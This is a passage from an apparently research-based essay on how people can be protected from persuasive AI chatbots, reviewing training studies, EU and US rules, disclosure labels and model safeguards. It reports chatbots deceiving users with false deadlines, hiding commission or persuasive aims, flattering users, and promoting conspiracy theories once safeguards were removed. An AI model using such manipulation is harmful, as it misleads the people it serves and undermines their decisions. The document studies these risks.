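The memory account also doesn't easily explain the results for the group that saw the original video twice. They did at least as well on the quiz as those who saw the explanation, yet were hardly better at spotting manipulation than people with no refresher. The game's refresher also raised quiz scores but had no significant effect on resistance. Remembering what a lesson contained is evidently not enough to resist manipulation. The quiz asked about things like the examples in the video, and people can remember those without remembering how to use them.

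The researchers also did not assign how well people remembered the lesson, so people who pay attention to a lesson may both remember it and judge posts more carefully. Some support for the role of memory does come from outside the group. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people who forget a correction are more likely to go back to believing the falsehood.

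For a course on AI, the results favour a short first lesson followed by practice. Maertens and colleagues found that a 30-second video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes, and they suggest using the time saved for refreshers. A sensible refresher might have the learner talk to a practice chatbot a week later and identify what the chatbot left out, though nobody seems to have tested this.

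### A course that lasted sixteen months

Gains from longer training can last much longer. In one study, the gains from natural-frequency training largely persisted for five weeks, but the best evidence of lasting gains comes from a semester of teaching. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 American students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes.

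The course taught five rules of reasoning, each in two steps. The teacher first presented a case so easy that students stated the rule themselves and agreed with it. For example, to introduce the need to compare options, he might describe someone who can choose one of three envelopes and takes the $5 in the first without looking in the others. For the rest of the semester, students were given harder cases mixed together, without being told which rule applied. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

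Students then rated how much reason a set of facts gave them to accept a bad conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). The table shows how much lower the trained students' ratings were among the 94 students who also took a test 16 months later.

| Rule | End of the course | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.8 | 1.1 |
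| Ignore time and money that can't be recovered | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Compare an option with the best alternative | 3.1 | 2.6 |

At 16 months, these gaps are between about 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations. The fifth rule, about runs of luck, showed no effect, probably because few students got that question wrong even before the course. The last rule in the table would be the most useful to the woman with the broken boiler, because it would prompt her to look for another way to pay before accepting the loan.

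Only 28 of the 94 had taken the course, and all of them had chosen it, so they may have been unusually keen on reasoning. Each test had only one question per rule, and the later test used new questions but the same format. One of the researchers had taught the course. Trained students also rated two sound arguments slightly lower (by 0.5 and 0.7 points at 16 months), which suggests a little extra scepticism, but these drops were much smaller than their improvement on the bad arguments.

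The course differed from a 30-second video in almost every way, so no one can say which part made its gains last. Months of varied practice with feedback are a plausible reason, but they are expensive to provide.

### Near and far transfer

Bishop and colleagues' later test measured near transfer, which means using a skill on new questions of a familiar kind. Far transfer means using it in a different setting, on a different kind of problem, without a cue that the training applies. Resisting a chatbot in daily life would usually require far transfer.

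Psychologists have looked for lasting and transferable gains from training against cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that either tested people at least two weeks after such training or measured far transfer. They counted an improvement as far transfer only if people behaved better in a realistic situation without knowing that it was a test. Answers to similar questions, or people's own reports of what they would do, didn't count.

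Only 12 of the 52 screened articles qualified. All 12 tested whether the effects lasted, and most found that some did, for up to 12 weeks. Games generally worked better than videos, and in three of four studies with repeated sessions, playing twice worked better than playing once. In one experiment, a video taught the definitions of biases better than the games did. Immediately afterwards, two of the three games had reduced the biases more than the video had, but 12 weeks later none of them had an advantage over it.

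In one study, people who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, apparently because they had practised on the test.

Only one of the 12 articles measured far transfer. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered business students in Paris a detective game of about 90 minutes. Players search for a missing neighbour, learn how often they looked only for evidence that fitted their theory, and practise looking for evidence against it.

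The students later received a business case in an ordinary class, from different staff, with no mention of the game. Each had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The money at stake favoured racing, and a graph of past failures showed no clear pattern. Only students who compared that graph with a second one, showing races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

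Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who hadn't. That is a fall of about 13 percentage points, or 19 per cent in relative terms, which is the figure in the journal's abstract. (Another copy of the paper gives 29 per cent, which doesn't fit these shares.)

The researchers didn't assign students to dates at random, so more diligent students may have signed up for earlier sessions. To check whether this explained the difference, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 94 students who had signed up to play within three days before or after the case. The difference was even larger in this group (48 against 73 per cent), which makes that explanation less likely.

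It is less certain that the effect lasted. Students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier chose to race 63 per cent of the time. Sellier and colleagues point out that this is not significantly worse than the 57 per cent among those who had played 11 days earlier. But the longer-delay group had only 57 students, and their 9-point advantage over untrained students could also be due to chance.

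Korteling and colleagues raise a different objection, that the students may have learned only to look for disconfirming evidence when someone hands them a hypothesis to test, and may still favour information that suits them as much as before. They call the evidence for far transfer marginal and conclude that there is too little of it to show that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

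A narrow trick could still be useful, because someone who routinely looks for evidence against her first choice has a defence against one-sided advice, whether or not the rest of her thinking has changed. A more serious difficulty is that the students already had the second graph in front of them, but a chatbot trying to persuade people to race can leave it out and keep arguing while they think.

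### From rating headlines to talking with an AI

The table sets out the steps between a typical inoculation test and a conversation in daily life.

| Situation after the lesson | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New posts, straight away | Many teams | Slightly better judgement after videos; disputed for games |
| New posts, weeks later | Maertens and colleagues | Fades quickly unless people practise |
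| Written posts after a video lesson | Same experiments | Carries over |
| Posts in a social media feed, with nobody asking for a judgement | Wang and colleagues | Effect mostly disappeared |
| A different kind of problem, unannounced | Sellier and colleagues | Better decisions, in one study without random assignment |
| A persuasive AI, straight after a lesson on AI | Fan and colleagues; Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Probably some protection |
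| A persuasive AI, after a lesson on headlines | Apparently nobody | Unknown |
| A persuasive AI, weeks after any lesson | Apparently nobody | Unknown |
| A real purchase or vote, with no sign of a test | Apparently nobody | Unknown |

Losses at different steps multiply. Suppose a course removes a third of a chatbot's persuasive effect on the same day. If half of that protection remains after a month, and half of the remainder carries over to a new chatbot selling a different product, the course removes only a twelfth of the effect. A chatbot that would have moved an untrained person by 12 points would then move her by 11. (The figures are invented, because nobody has measured the two losses.)

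Whether the tutorial's benefits last and carry over to a new product is untested, but a follow-up study would be cheap. Fan and colleagues could invite their participants back a month after the tutorial to talk to an agent with a new product, and compare them with people who had never taken the tutorial. Giving only half of the trained group a refresher would also show whether the memory findings hold for AI.

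### Does relying on AI wear the skills away?

People may also lose skills between lessons because an AI now does the work that would have kept them in practice. The best evidence so far comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension.

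In the first experiment, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

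Some of that gap was probably an artefact. The researchers excluded people who solved very few of the early problems, and weak students with an AI could more easily solve enough to stay in the sample. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points (71 against 77 per cent, *d* = 0.20), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

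How well people did on the final problems depended on how they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may simply have cared less about the task.

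The people who worked alone had just practised on a dozen problems. Those who asked the chatbot for answers missed that practice and perhaps got used to making less effort, though ten or fifteen minutes is unlikely to have taken away anyone's ability to do fractions. Missing practice and making less effort could each matter for protection against persuasion, because turning "halves your risk" into counts takes both some arithmetic and the patience to do it.

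Longer-term evidence suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually declined. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

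Surveys provide weaker evidence. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't show that AI weakened anyone's skills, because people who already disliked thinking hard may be the ones who rely on AI.

The same survey found that AI shifts people's effort from producing work to checking it. In principle, this could give them regular practice in the skill they need against a persuasive chatbot. But the browsing data show that people rarely follow a chatbot's links, which suggests that most get little of this practice.

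Only one of these studies tested a skill close to resisting persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month, and they got worse at judging news straight after using a chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. With four items per person at each stage, the study could have missed a real decline. Everyone used the AI, so the study also can't separate its influence from boredom or harder items.

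How the chatbot helped may again have made a difference. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake news without help, and those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations fit the results for fractions, but Rani and colleagues treat them as exploratory, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly concludes that in education, guided use of AI can support critical thinking, while unstructured reliance tends to replace it.

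An AI could therefore refresh people's fading skills by making them attempt a judgement before showing them its own. But a company that profits when users agree quickly with its AI has little reason to build it that way.

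## Can training reach enough people?

Training protects only the people who take it, so a programme's effect on a population depends on its reach (how many people can take it) and its uptake (how many of them do), as well as its effect on each person and its cost. Reach is the easiest of these to count but the least informative.

### Five cents a view

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million American users who had recently watched news or political videos. Users could skip the advertisements, and 967,347 of them (18 per cent) watched for at least 30 seconds. Each of those views cost about $0.05.

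Within 24 hours, YouTube showed some of these viewers a single question. They read a sentence, such as one saying that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem, and chose which manipulation technique it contained. The 11,432 viewers who answered were slightly more likely to choose correctly than 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. The difference was *h* = 0.09, where *h* compares two percentages much as *d* compares two averages. This is at most 4.5 percentage points, and just below the *h* of 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest.

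If everyone who watched gained as much as those who answered, the campaign taught at most 44,000 people to recognise a technique they would otherwise have missed. That is less than 1% of the 5.4 million, but it is cheap, at a little over $1 per person taught.

It is less clear what those people gained. They typically answered the test question about 18 hours after watching, and later experiments suggest that the effect of such videos fades within two weeks unless people practise. Every test sentence was manipulative, so the results couldn't show whether viewers had also become suspicious of honest ones. The viewers had also chosen not to skip the advertisement, while the comparison group never had that choice, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect the viewers' greater interest in the subject.

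Later campaigns have been much larger. In May 2024, a month before the European elections, Moonshot joined Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw in launching prebunking videos across the European Union, according to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. The videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Survey experiments found slight gains, but among people who had agreed to watch. The European Commission and media regulators also ran a video campaign before the elections, on social media, television and radio in all 27 member states. The Commission lists the campaign's channels and 24 languages but reports no measured effect.

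### Several hours in a classroom

The best evidence that training can last and still reach many people comes from schools. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a media-literacy course in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. A state agency recruited 13,592 students whose households were interested in a free certificate course. The researchers randomly assigned each village to lessons on health misinformation or lessons in conversational English. The misinformation course covered biased thinking, judging sources, and how to disagree with a relative who shares a false remedy.

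The Informed Health Choices project teaches children to question claims about treatments, such as the claim that a medicine must be good because it is new or widely used. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that followed children in 120 Ugandan schools for a year. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines three later trials in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. All four trials assigned whole schools at random, and ordinary teachers gave the lessons after a short workshop.

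| Trial | Students | Teaching | At the end | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 13,592, aged 13 to 18 | Four 90-minute sessions | Discernment 0.32 standard deviations higher than in the English classes | 0.26 higher after four months |
| Uganda, primary | 10,183 tested at the end of term, mostly aged 10 to 12 | Nine 80-minute lessons | 69% passed a test, against 27% of untrained children | 80% against 51% after a year |
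| Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, secondary | 11,344, average age about 16 | Ten 40-minute lessons | 58% against 26% | 53% against 29% after a year |

The Bihar figures include students who missed lessons. Students attended three of the four sessions on average, so the effect on those who attended all four was probably larger. Six of the eight news stories in the first test had not come up in class. Four months after the course, Amar and colleagues also asked about political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election. The course had not covered politics, yet trained students were 0.31 standard deviations better than untrained students at telling the true stories from the false ones. At first, trained students also doubted true health stories slightly more, but that difference was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

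The number of hours seems to matter. Amar and colleagues note that an earlier one-hour, face-to-face course in India had no effect. Their own course cost about $4.84 per student, nearly a hundred times as much as a YouTube view. They estimate it would cost less than $1 per student if existing schoolteachers taught it and someone else had already paid to develop it.

The Ugandan children's results are harder to interpret. Untrained children improved a great deal over the year, perhaps because they were older and had seen the test before. Only 62 per cent of the trained children and 45 per cent of the untrained ones took the second test. Nsangi and colleagues calculated that the trained children's advantage in average score would shrink from 16.7 percentage points to 6.4 under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing children.

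One of the twelve ideas in the Ugandan lessons, that people with conflicting interests may make misleading claims, applies directly to a chatbot that earns commission. After a year, 47 per cent of trained children answered both questions about this idea correctly, compared with 37 per cent of untrained children. This was the smallest gain on any idea the lessons covered, while the gain on distrusting personal anecdotes was about 30 points after adjustment. Children may find it harder to reason about a speaker's motives than about evidence, or the lessons may have spent less time on motives.

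The secondary-school trials came closest to testing the skill in daily life. A year after the lessons, Chesire and colleagues asked ten students from each school to recall a health claim they had met in the past week. Among students who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62 per cent of the trained group judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42 per cent of the untrained group. But the reasons students gave for whether they would act on the claim did not differ substantially between the groups.

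Half of the teachers also said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples, a side effect that should worry course designers.

None of these courses tested students against an AI or any other persuader that could reply. In Bihar, only 19 per cent of students used the internet.

### Ten seconds at work

Workplace training against phishing has a much poorer record. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the warning signs.

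*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. The researchers randomly assigned those who clicked to one of four kinds of training page or to an error message with no training content.

Trained employees clicked on phishing links only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, as a message about an Outlook password caught fewer than 2 per cent of recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy caught 31 per cent. An attacker who tries several messages and keeps the best one could easily cancel out the benefit of this training. A company that tunes a chatbot to persuade may be able to cancel out the benefit of training people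 to resist it, though nobody has compared the two effects.

Low uptake explains part of the result. More than half of all visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. The design also limited the training's reach, because only employees who clicked saw it. About one in ten clicked in a typical month, though 56 per cent clicked at least once over the eight months.

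Employees who had finished an interactive exercise later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than those who had received one and not finished it. They may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because carefulness alone should also have given an advantage to employees who finished a page of plain text, and they had none. Still, nobody assigned people to finish the exercises, so the question remains open.

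Making training mandatory didn't obviously help either. The hospital system also required every employee to take a yearly security course, and about 84 per cent were up to date. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison would miss a permanent benefit, but earlier research on security training suggests that the gains fade, often within months.

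Other field studies are similarly discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that a voluntary training page did not help people avoid later attacks and may even have made them click more. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for clicking again. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reminding people that phishing exists. Such reminders resemble the notices that reduced AI persuasion when people read them just before a conversation.

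*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, one of which had a more hopeful result. Among 355 students and staff at a university, mindfulness training made people less likely to fall for phishing than either extra rules or no training. A habit of stopping to think may be easier to use at work than a list of warning signs.

The schools and the hospital differed in two ways that both favoured the schools. Students had several hours of teaching, while most hospital staff spent only a few seconds on their training. Students also knew they were being tested, while the hospital recorded what busy staff did when they weren't expecting a test. We can't tell from these studies how much each difference contributed. The distinction matters for AI persuasion because a better course could fix the lack of teaching time, but people would still meet persuasive chatbots while doing something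 else.

### A population estimate

A rough calculation shows how reach, effect and fading combine:

reduction in average persuasion = share of people trained × reduction in persuasion at first × share of the effect that remains

If 40 per cent of adults take a course that cuts persuasion by 48 per cent at first, and 38 per cent of that effect remains after a month, the reduction across all adults at that point is about 7 per cent (0.40 × 0.48 × 0.38 ≈ 0.073).

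The result is only illustrative, as these inputs come from different studies. The 40 per cent is an assumption. The 48 per cent comes from experiments in which people read a short notice about persuasive AI rather than taking a course. The 38 per cent is the share of a written climate science message's effect that remained after 29 days (0.28 ÷ 0.74), in an experiment that did not involve AI.

The calculation is more useful for seeing which input matters most. Each row of the table changes one of them.

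| Change | Reduction in average persuasion |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Uptake is 18 per cent, as with the YouTube advertisements | 3% |
| The first effect is 19 per cent, as with the 15-minute tutorial on language models | 3% |
| 81 per cent of the effect remains, as in Bihar after four months | 16% |
| Everyone takes the course | 18% |

Making the effects of training last would help nearly as much as training every adult in the country, and is probably easier. But the Bihar course took six hours of class time, so a government can't assume that as many adults would take it as would watch a short video.

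The formula also assumes that everyone has the same number of persuasive conversations. Suppose the 40 per cent who take the course have only 20 per cent of these conversations, because the people who use chatbots most are the least likely to enrol. The reduction across all conversations would then be less than 4 per cent.

However, a course that trains one child may reach two or three people, because students can share what they learn with their families. In Bihar, the parents of trained students were 0.27 standard deviations better than other parents at judging health stories, about the same as the advantage their children still had after four months. The students had taken home printed summaries and discussed the lessons with their families. Amar and colleagues could reliably detect this effect only for health stories, so the parents may have learned facts about health rather than a general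 skill.

### Who is missed

School courses miss anyone who has left school, which includes nearly all the people who borrow money, choose a pension or vote. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's article on the Bihar trial lists two open problems: teaching these adults, and persuading governments to adopt such a course when some politicians benefit from misinformation.

The Ugandan project did try to teach adults. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 675 parents of primary school children to hear either a podcast about judging health claims or ordinary health announcements. Research assistants visited the parents every week for seven to ten weeks and played them two episodes at a time. The podcast worked well at first, but over the following year the share of its listeners who passed a test of this skill fell by a third,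 to 47 per cent, and by then 40 per cent of the other parents passed too.

The parents' advantage faded much more than the secondary students' did. Parents mostly listened, whereas students did exercises in class. Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice might have helped the parents. A public campaign would also lack weekly visits, and most people would probably not listen to thirteen episodes unprompted.

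Video advertisements can reach older people, and the European videos slightly improved judgement among people over 45. But none of the longer courses enrolled retired people as a group, so nobody knows whether several hours of teaching would help them as much as it helped teenagers.

Heavy chatbot users have received even less attention, and none of these trials compared people by how often they use chatbots. Heavy users might gain the most from training because they would use the skill most often, or they might be the hardest to teach because they already feel at home with the technology. In one experiment with a manipulative chatbot, people who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's suggestions. If heavy users also trust AI more, a voluntary course would attract the people who need it less.

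According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, fact-checks on social media often fail to reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation. A compulsory school course avoids having to persuade people to enrol, but it doesn't remove every inequality. In the secondary-school trials, students who read English poorly passed less often than fluent readers, and the lessons seemed to work better in small classes. In Bihar, about two in five children drop out before the tenth grade.

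### Updating the lessons

Developing and testing a course takes much longer than releasing a new chatbot. Teachers taught the Informed Health Choices lessons to secondary students in 2022, and Chesire and colleagues published the one-year results in October 2024. AI companies replaced their leading models several times in that time. If a course on AI persuasion had to pass the same test before schools adopted it, pupils would be learning about old models.

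How much this matters depends on what the course teaches. Advice on the current habits of chatbots, such as their tone or favourite phrases, would go out of date quickly. A guidebook for spotting AI-written articles failed almost completely once a model changed its style. Questions about the decision itself, such as what a loan will cost in total, should stay useful for longer. The Bihar students' success with political stories supports this, since some general skill carried over to a completely different subject. But they were still judging short statements, and that skill may not carry over to a better chatbot, where the persuader changes as well.

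The need to train teachers is another constraint. Only about two-thirds of secondary teachers who hadn't attended the workshop passed the test their own students took, compared with 97 per cent of those who had. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, a study of the lessons in Kenya, also lists the workshop among the reasons they worked, along with support from education officials and school management. If every new generation of chatbots required a new syllabus, teachers would also need a new round of workshops.

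Short videos are easier to replace, and phishing trainers already send a new imitation email every month. A school could keep its lessons on decisions unchanged and update only the chatbot that pupils practise on. Pupils would then always argue with a recent model, and their teachers would not have to understand how it differed from the last one. But a practice chatbot needs computers and an internet connection, whereas the teachers in Bihar managed with a blackboard and printed sheets.

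## Does regulating the AI protect people better?

A rule or safeguard that changes the chatbot itself can protect everyone who uses it, including people who would never take a lesson. How well it protects them depends on what it changes. European law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but when researchers tested this disclosure, it made no measurable difference to persuasion. A notice that also explained the chatbot's goal halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, though the law doesn't require that explanation.

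### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. Guidelines from the European Commission split the ban into four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by making them much less able to reach an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
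4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the guidelines tell authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. But the ban can still apply when nobody intended the manipulation, such as when a chatbot picked up manipulative habits from its training data or from a training process that rewarded them.

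Suppose the shopping app that offers the £1,000 boiler loan operates in the EU. Its false deadline is deceptive, and its remark about freezing children is arguably manipulative. A regulator would still have to show that a loan costing £320 does significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It might apply if the app targeted people who were short of money, but it also requires significant harm.

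Ordinary consumer law may protect her better. According to the Commission's guidelines, a commercial practice can break EU consumer law even if it is only likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way. A chatbot that used true statements to hide its commission could therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act's ban. But consumer law only applies to companies selling things, so it doesn't cover campaigns seeking votes.

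Political persuasion can fall outside the guidelines' description of lawful persuasion without breaking the ban. The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as transparent about the system's objectives, which excludes a campaign chatbot instructed to hide its aim. But to show that the chatbot broke the ban, someone would also have to show that voters suffered significant harm by changing their minds about, say, a tax.

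The Act's other relevant rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies must design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot can comply without revealing who pays for its advice or what it is meant to achieve.

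American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't apply to the shopping app. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

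In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that address manipulation more directly. They would ban humanlike chatbots from using misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions.

AI companies also set rules for their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it assesses before releasing a model, saying it would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour and on restricting their use in political campaigns. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks that September. The principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 include not manipulating people. Companies can change these policies whenever they like, and their models might not follow them.

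### Labels that say "AI"

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the European label in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty took effect. The researchers, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to promote one of 60 policies. All participants knew the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy.

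One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Their banner read that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion".

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
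|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an identity-label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it. But they learned nothing new from it, because at least 98 per cent of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

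A label can also fail when people learn something new from it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some people were told that the author was an AI, some were told that it was a human expert, and the rest saw no label.

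Only 31 per cent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument, while nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The arguments still changed the two groups' views by about the same amount (a difference of 0.1 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people find a logical, factual argument credible whoever wrote it. That seems sensible, because readers who know that a machine wrote an argument still don't know whether it is true or what it leaves out.

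Identity labels may still protect people from other harms, such as phone calls in which an AI pretends to be their grandson. But the Commission claims in its guidelines that labelling chatbots reduces the risk of harmful effects on people's opinions and beliefs, and these experiments don't support that. Telling people they are talking to an AI could even backfire if they would otherwise have taken it for a person. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

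### Notices that reveal the aim

By contrast, people who saw the intent disclosure reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. They did not become significantly angrier. The extra arguing fits the earlier evidence that people resist persuasion better when they argue back.

A legal duty to disclose intent might achieve less than the experiment did. The researchers had told the chatbot to conceal its goal, and the card showed people that unusually damning instruction. A company that had to publish its instructions would presumably remove such a line first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure of the aim, the method and the concealment together, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without that line. Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand's notices reduced persuasion without mentioning concealment,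 though by fewer points.

People may also stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. Because every chatbot in the experiment was trying to persuade, the results don't show whether participants could discern persuasion or simply distrusted chatbots.

People who saw the disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to show a similar notice, and might lose trust. It would then have a reason to avoid chatbots, even where they would help people make better decisions.

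### Why warnings about flattery did less

A warning can accurately describe a chatbot's behaviour without much reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was not human. A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this can damage relationships and well-being.

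The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18). But the warnings did not make people significantly less sure that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends.

The difference between warnings' apparent success in politics and their apparent failure against flattery may be smaller than it looks. The flattery warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand's political notices reduced attitude change by an average of 2.1 points, which is also about 0.08 standard deviations, since one standard deviation on their scale was 25 points. The political experiments asked for people's opinions both before and after the conversation, which makes small effects easier to detect, while Ibrahim and colleagues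 asked only afterwards. By the standard Ibrahim and colleagues set in advance, their results on whether people felt they were right are inconclusive rather than negative. They also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

They had enough participants to detect an effect as large as that of the British intent disclosure (*d* = 0.25), but found none. The most likely reason is that people already want to defend their political opinions, and a warning about political persuasion gives them a reason to do so. When a chatbot tells someone that she behaved well, she has no opponent, so to resist she has to argue against herself.

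Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also believe that flattery affects others but not themselves, or a warning may make them feel they understand the system, so they rely on it more. The paper cites another study in which warnings failed to stop a flattering chatbot from making people overconfident about politics. This suggests that the warnings fail because of the flattery rather than the topic of conversation. If so, changing the chatbot's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side, is a better remedy than warning people about it.

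### Changing what the model will argue

A safeguard inside the model doesn't depend on users paying attention. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well such safeguards work. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it.

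Without effective safeguards, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. After researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, it raised belief by 13.6 points when told to promote a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to debunk one. OpenAI's standard version protected people hardly any better. When told to promote a theory, it tried to in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

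In the third experiment, the researchers also told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when debunking one. The share of its claims that were false when promoting a theory fell from 23 to 6 per cent.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 15 per cent of conversations, the AI refused to argue for the theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64 per cent of its former effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the refusals, but by their figures, the weaker arguments seem to have mattered slightly more. If the AI had argued for the theory every time, with 64 per cent of its former effect, it would have raised belief by about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for about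 4 of the 7 points by which the effect fell, and refusals for about 3.

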